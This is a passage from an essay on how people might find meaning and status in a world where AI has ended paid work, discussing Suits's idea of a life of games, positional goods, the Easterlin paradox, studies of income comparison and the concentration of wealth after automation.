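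Even for women the new roles brought mixed results. Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that American women's reported happiness had fallen since the 1970s. According to Marinescu, it fell among both mothers with jobs and mothers at home, perhaps because society now expected them to succeed at work and at home. Germaine Greer had warned against this kind of exchange, saying she had not fought to get women out from behind vacuum cleaners to put them on the board of Hoover. She objected to judging people by how much they produce, a habit that a society without jobs would have to give up.

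### Friends and chosen challenges

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects meaning to come mostly from other people. He also argues that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though others are far faster than he is. He thinks people could still spend years on very difficult projects, as they do now when they try to make a discovery or start a company.

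He is right about cycling, but research and business are different because other people want the results. A town's second-best doctor is happy in her work because the best one cannot see every patient, so hundreds of people still need her. If the best doctor were an AI that could see everybody at once, she would have no patients, and she may find being unnecessary much harder to live with than being second-best.

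The point about relationships is stronger, because friends want each other's company, not just the best company available. But more money and free time do not automatically bring people together. Stevenson reports that the average time Americans spend with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. Recipients of Germany's basic income saw more of their friends, though nearly all the recipients also had jobs.

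Friends also rely on each other for practical things, such as advice, a lift to hospital or a loan. If AI and a basic income provided all of this, friendships would depend only on affection. Some would improve, but others might fade, because people often become close by helping each other.

### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would play games, and he considered this a good way to live. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition has three parts, which Danaher illustrates with golf. A game has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest method, which in golf would be to carry the ball there. The players accept those rules because they want to play.

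On this definition, many things become games once machines can do them. A person who makes a table by hand when a factory could make a better one has chosen an inefficient method because she likes it. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, in the sense that winning serves no higher purpose, but the skill, friendships and frustration involved are still real.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives two reasons why a life spent playing games could be good. Succeeding at a difficult game is a real achievement, because the player has to work out many steps and complete them successfully. Games are also activities worth doing for their own sake, which Aristotle valued. In golf, for example, nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, so all the value is in playing.

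Danaher then argues that games would suit people who love a craft:

1. Devoting oneself to a skill for its own sake is a good way to live.
2. The need to make money distorts it, for example by pushing a furniture maker into mass production.
3. A world of games would remove that pressure.
4. Such a world would therefore be the best place for a life of craft.

Crafts gain something from being useful. A chair maker learns partly from customers whose chairs break, and may lose a reason to make chairs well if nobody sits on them. Chess masters show that people can keep high standards in an activity with no practical use, but they have opponents who exploit their mistakes.

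Danaher also has to explain why people would take up a craft at all. He cites basic-income experiments as evidence that people use the money to improve themselves and their families, but the recipients in Texas and Illinois mostly chose leisure. He also argues that idleness may not be a vice, since it frees people from other people's demands. He takes the *hikikomori*, about half a million young Japanese who have withdrawn into their homes, as a sign of how heavy those demands have become. He does not recommend their isolation, but wants people to have more time for family and friends.

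Hurka himself doubts that games are enough, because the players have lost touch with larger goods such as knowledge and helping others. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* also rejects game-like virtual worlds as the solution, although it argues that life without wage work could be meaningful enough in other ways. Danaher replies to Hurka that those larger goods matter only because the world is imperfect. People need rescuing only because they suffer, and it would be wrong to prolong their suffering so that others could feel useful.

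That argument is a good reply to anyone who would hold back the machines, but it does not make up for what the doctors lose. It also assumes a perfect world, which a basic income and a cure for ageing would not create. People would still grieve, quarrel and feel lonely. If they came to rely on AI for comfort as well as medicine, they would do less to relieve each other's suffering.

Suits was less sure of his utopia than its defenders are. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines people who want to build houses and solve scientific problems although computers can do both. They are free to do carpentry and science as games, but they cannot bear to think of them that way. They gradually persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that old problems need new solutions. Eventually they declare the computers enemies of humanity and ban them.

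## Status when everyone has enough

The house-builders in Suits's story could not bear to be unnecessary. People also care how they rank compared with others, and more wealth may do little to satisfy that desire. Among a hundred people, only ten can be in the top tenth, however rich all hundred become. If living well depends on ranking above other people, no rise in output can make everyone live well.

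Status is a person's standing in a group compared with its other members. It often comes with income, respect or purpose, but it differs from all three. A bishop on a small salary has high status, and winning the lottery may do little for a person's status. A woman who looks after her disabled brother may have a strong sense of purpose without money or status. A society could give everybody respect, in the sense of treating them as equals whose views count.

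### What growth cannot supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. As people meet their basic needs, they want more of these things, so extra output satisfies them less and less.

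Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow without a loss of quality, such as Old Master paintings, seashore and top jobs. Economists now mostly follow Robert Frank, who calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have.

Status is positional in both senses, but many goods are positional in only one. A keen swimmer may want a house by the sea even if nobody else ever finds out she has one, but she still has to outbid other buyers because the coast is limited. Suits are positional in the other sense. Factories can make as many good suits as people want, but they cannot make everyone's suit smarter than average.

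Hirsch described three things that happen when too many people want a good in fixed supply:

- Crowding. Families move to a quiet suburb until it is no longer quiet.
- An auction. The price rises until only the richest can pay.
- A longer obstacle course. Employers ask for more qualifications, so people study for years to get jobs their parents got without a degree.

Full automation would shorten the obstacle course, since few jobs would be left to compete for. It would do nothing about crowding or auctions.

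In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), Timothy B. Lee agrees with Hirsch that some goods are limited but thinks he was too pessimistic about the consequences. Hirsch pointed out that not everyone can own a holiday home in the Hamptons or send a child to Harvard. But a family that wants sea air can go to another beach, and a student who wants to learn physics can learn it elsewhere. Only people who want the most exclusive address or the most famous degree have no substitute.

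Some sceptics go further than Hirsch and call "post-scarcity" an empty promise because, they argue, space, energy, security, health and status will never be abundant. Critics reply that this argument treats competition for limited resources and the wish for status as the same thing. They have a point, because the items on the list differ in how scarce they are. One person's good health takes nothing from anyone else, and a healthy person does not need ever more of it. Energy is limited, but people can produce much more than they do now. Land is nearly fixed. Only status is scarce by definition, so it is the only item that more output could never supply.

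### How much of a gain would survive comparison

A simple formula can show how much comparison matters:

well-being = ln(own income) − b × ln(average income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of income adds the same amount, and b measures how much other people's income hurts. If everyone's income rises tenfold, each person gains (1 − b) × ln(10), or about (1 − b) × 2.3. At b = 0, people ignore their neighbours' income and gain the full 2.3. At b = 0.5 they gain 1.15. At b = 1 they gain nothing, because only the ratio of their income to the average matters.

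The result is worse if the gains are uneven. Suppose average income rises tenfold because the owners of machines become very rich, while a woman living on a basic income sees hers only double. If she compares herself with the average, her well-being changes by 0.69 − 2.3b, so she ends up worse off if b is above 0.3. She gains even at a higher b if she instead compares herself with neighbours who receive the same payment.

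### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans had not become steadily happier as their country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the modern version, which O'Connor and Easterlin worked out together. In this version, richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries that grow faster do not become happier faster over the long run.

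One explanation is that people compare themselves with others. If only relative income affects happiness (b = 1), a pay rise for everyone makes nobody happier. Another explanation is adaptation, in which people get used to a better life and expect more. This could reduce the gains from abundance even if nobody compared themselves with their neighbours.

Neither explains why richer countries are happier than poorer ones. O'Connor argues that the countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt job protection and social insurance, and that these policies made their people happier.

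Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers are the paradox's best-known critics. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), they looked for an income above which more money stops making people more satisfied and concluded that if there is one, "we are yet to reach it".

Stevenson and Wolfers' earlier paper, *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), gives more direct evidence on b. Within one country, everyone faces the same average income, so someone with twice another person's income gains the full 0.69. If one country is twice as rich as another, both own and average income are doubled, so the gain is only (1 − b) × 0.69. Stevenson and Wolfers found similar gains within and between countries, which implies that b is near zero.

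There are two reasons to think that b is higher than this. Surveys usually record one year's income, which may be unusually good or bad, so the effect of lasting income within a country is probably larger than it looks. People may also compare themselves with foreigners. If a Nigerian compares her life with what she sees of America, comparing country averages would miss the effect on her.

Following countries over time avoids the second problem, but researchers disagree about how to do it. O'Connor uses trends long enough to cover a full business cycle, because happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. He also sets apart 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began after their economies collapsed, since their later gains may only be a recovery. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, studied 118 series of surveys from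 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years, and found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. O'Connor reports that, even with the largest effect he and Easterlin estimated, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise happiness by one point. But that much extra growth would make people only 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. At the same rate, a tenfold rise in income would add about 2.3 points, roughly the gap between Kenya and the United States in recent surveys. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* makes a similar argument, adding up Easterlin's small effects over 40 years in a country as populous as Ethiopia. However, the link between growth and happiness in Easterlin and O'Connor's data is not statistically significant,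 so the true effect could be zero.

Easterlin thought governments could make people happier in the long run by providing full employment and a safety net. An AI utopia would provide a larger safety net than any in history, but hardly any employment.

### Neighbours' pay and imaginary worlds

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' self-reported happiness to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, which would put b close to 1.

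*Where the streets have no name* found in American data that people were less happy when others of their own age earned more, but found no such effect when others in the same area did. Perhaps people now compare themselves more with old classmates, whose holidays they see online, than with their neighbours.

Surveys about imaginary worlds give lower figures. Harvard Magazine describes one by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who questioned 257 staff, teachers and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between a world where they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000, and a world where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first. By the formula, that choice makes sense only if b is above a third, because the second world doubles a person's own income but multiplies everyone else's by eight.

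*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) put similar choices to a larger and more representative sample of Americans. People may be reluctant to admit envy, so the researchers paid participants for correctly predicting what most others would choose. On average, participants would give up 0.164 per cent of their own income to lower the average income by 1 per cent, which puts b at about 0.16. But 41 per cent preferred richer peers, possibly because rich neighbours pay for better schools and parks.

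The study also distinguished between being richer than others and being seen as richer. People would give up 0.259 per cent of their income for others to think them 1 per cent richer. Being privately richer than others was worth at most a fifth as much as being publicly richer. In 2001 it became easy to look up any Norwegian's income online, and Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap between rich and poor Norwegians then widened by 29 per cent. Keeping incomes private might therefore reduce how much people suffer from comparison, even if incomes were no more equal.

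| Evidence | Implied b | Gain if all incomes rise tenfold | Worth the same as a rise for one person alone of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Wolfers, comparing countries | About 0 | 2.3 | 10 times |
| Bottan and colleagues | 0.16 | 1.9 | 6.9 times |
| Harvard survey, typical respondent | About 0.33 | 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| Luttmer | About 1 | About 0 | None |

The range is wide, and none of the studies observed a tenfold rise. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the surveys altogether, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers set out the questions and that people's choices show they want real income. Migration supports this. A Filipino teacher who becomes a cleaner in London usually gives up rank for money, although she may still have high status in the village where she sends some of it.

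b also varies by country and by type of good. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, found that British people compare incomes more than Americans do. The economist Robin Hanson's summary of the research, *Mea Culpa*, includes a Swedish study in which income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found a smaller contrast between goods. Their respondents cared how their holidays compared with other people's, and also wanted good cars and houses for their own sake.

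That is fairly good news for the utopian case, which promises free time and health as well as money. A man who recovers from cancer gains a great deal even if all his neighbours recover too. But once everyone has enough, people could also start competing over other things. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, found that Germans cared most about how they compared with others on household income and their children's IQ.

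### Ranks without earnings

Most people who improve their position in society today do it by earning. Someone who starts with nothing, saves $10,000 a year from her wages and earns a 5 per cent return has about $664,000 after thirty years. If AI ended wages, she could no longer do this, and her position would depend mainly on what her family already owned.

Suppose one family owns $1 million, another owns $100,000, and both reinvest everything at 5 per cent. The first will always be ten times as rich as the second. If the first family earns 7 per cent instead, it will be 26 times as rich after fifty years.

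*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives reasons to expect larger fortunes to earn higher returns. Rich investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies that small savers cannot reach. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New fortunes now change who is richest in every generation, because founders of successful companies often start without much money. If AI systems founded the companies, the profits would go to whoever owned the systems.

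Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Some people would still move up or down the wealth ranking. A commenter on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects patient people to gain on impatient ones, but mostly among the very rich. A woman who saved $3,000 a year from her basic income would have about $199,000 after thirty years, while $1 million left invested would have grown to $4.3 million.

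Earning a higher place in society is already harder than many people think. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that about 7.5 per cent of American children from the poorest fifth of families reach the richest fifth, compared with the 20 per cent who would do so if parents' income made no difference. Many more people make smaller moves, from renting to owning or from the shop floor to management, but AI could end those too. Taxes and schemes that spread ownership could narrow the gaps between families, but they would not give an ambitious 20-year-old a new way to get ahead.

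Some paid work might survive because people want a human to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more needs, people will care more about status and will pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because producers cannot scale them up. Talented people without capital would then still have one way to get ahead. But this work could not support everyone, since a theatre needs far more spectators than performers.

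### More money for the same beach

Extra cash can raise the price of goods in fixed supply without giving anyone more of them. If a hundred families want the ten flats that overlook a beach, there will still be only ten flats after every family receives $12,000.

Abundance could also raise the prices of goods in fixed supply, but not always. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a machine-made good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. The effect of abundance on land rents depends on total spending on the machine-made good.

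Suppose a town has resources worth 100 and uses 60 to produce machine-made goods and 40 to produce everything else. If people spend as much on land as on everything else, rents come to 40. If automation then cuts the total cost of machine-made goods to 20, people have more left to bid for land, and rents double to 80. But if people buy so many more of the cheaper goods that the total rises to 80, rents fall to 20. Cheaper machine-made goods therefore make land more expensive only once people no longer want many more of them.

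Redistribution may not make land cheaper either, because poorer people may spend their extra money on it too, but it can change who gets the land. In a version of Song's model where people spend equally on land and everything else, each person's share of land use is the average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Suppose everyone has the same purchasing power, but half the population owns all the land equally. Each owner can afford to live on three times as much land as each renter. Equal cash payments would not bring equal access to good locations unless ownership was more equal as well.

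Bidding among the very rich may only partly affect ordinary homes. Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to compete for the world's most beautiful beach but not for family houses around Kansas City.

### Would a universal payment carry stigma?

Living on benefits carries a stigma in many countries, partly because claimants have to prove that they are poor. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson mocked this approach in 1999 by imagining the letters an official might send with the cheques, explaining to the ugly and the untalented why they deserved compensation. A universal basic income would need no such letter, because everyone would get the same payment, whether rich or poor.

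A Canadian experiment suggests that opening a payment to everyone reduces its stigma. From 1974 to 1979, every household in Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed income if its earnings fell low enough. The sociologist David Calnitsky later read residents' survey answers from the time and found that people attached less shame to this income than to welfare, and that some who had refused welfare on principle accepted the guaranteed income.

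But most people in Dauphin had jobs, and the scheme topped up their wages. In an automated economy, everyone might receive the payment but only some people would depend on it. If nine people in ten lived on it, they would have little reason to feel ashamed in front of each other, though they might still feel looked down on by the tenth, who lived on dividends. If only three in ten lived on it, as could happen halfway through the transition, the stigma might be as bad as it is for unemployed people now.

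Money may not make up for lost status. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews evidence that income and status can move in opposite directions, so a worker whose job changes because of AI could be fully compensated and still feel that he has lost status. People who fear losing status tend to become more nostalgic and more hostile to outsiders, which can push them towards anti-establishment parties of the right. Stevenson thinks the Luddites and Chartists in early industrial Britain were also protesting about lost status and control as much as about pay.

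### Many ladders

Only one person can be the best in a society that ranks everybody on a single scale, but most societies have many scales. *What is Work For?* describes even today's labour market as several competing hierarchies of prestige, in which a nurse and a banker may each think their own job more admirable. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people would envy each other less if society had many measures of success and no agreement on which mattered most.

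People who take part in more activities have a better chance of ranking highly in at least one. If a person's rank in each of k activities is independent of the others, her chance of being in the top tenth of at least one is 1 − 0.9^k. That is 10 per cent with one activity, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. People with free time could try more activities, and a village choir or a Sunday football league gives its members standing among people they know, however rich people elsewhere are.

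The calculation is too optimistic, because a person's ranks on different ladders are not independent. Healthy, confident people tend to do well at many things. People also rank the ladders themselves, and few would give the best darts player in the village as much status as an Olympic champion. Some ladders are harmful, as when young men gain status in a gang through violence.

The bigger danger is that money could buy the top places on every status ladder. In 1983 the political philosopher Michael Walzer called a good dominant if people who have it can use it to get most other goods. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) quotes his point that capital has not been the only such good, since people have also risen through political power, religious office and charisma. Walzer wanted to stop any one good from becoming dominant, for example by banning the sale of votes and public offices.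 Having many ladders would work better if societies limited what wealth could buy. In amateur sport, a basic income might make competition fairer, because a cleaner's son could train for as many hours as a banker's son.

### Rank without pay, and respect without rank

Wages have been a main source of rank for only a small part of human history. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes how hunter-gatherers gained standing through skill and by sharing with relatives, while medieval Europeans mostly held theirs through land, inherited rank and obligations to a lord. Societies can therefore organise status without pay, but the result may be no better. Medieval rank depended largely on what a person's parents had owned, which is close to what Trammell and Patel fear.

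Respect offers another solution, because people can have it without outranking anybody. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that machines can lower the market value of people's labour without lowering the worth of the people. This moral claim is hard to deny, since few people think a child or a retired bricklayer is worth less because nobody would hire them. But it is not a prediction of how people will behave, because someone can believe that all people have equal worth and still ignore a party guest who has nothing to say about work.

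Equal respect would also not satisfy people who want to be admired more than others. Societies can partly restrain that wish, though. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how the !Kung of the Kalahari greet a hunter who has killed a large animal by complaining that it is thin and hardly worth carrying home. They told Lee that they do this to stop a successful hunter from thinking of himself as a chief. The custom works in a small band whose members see each other every day and need each other's meat, but people living on dividends from machines would need each other much less.
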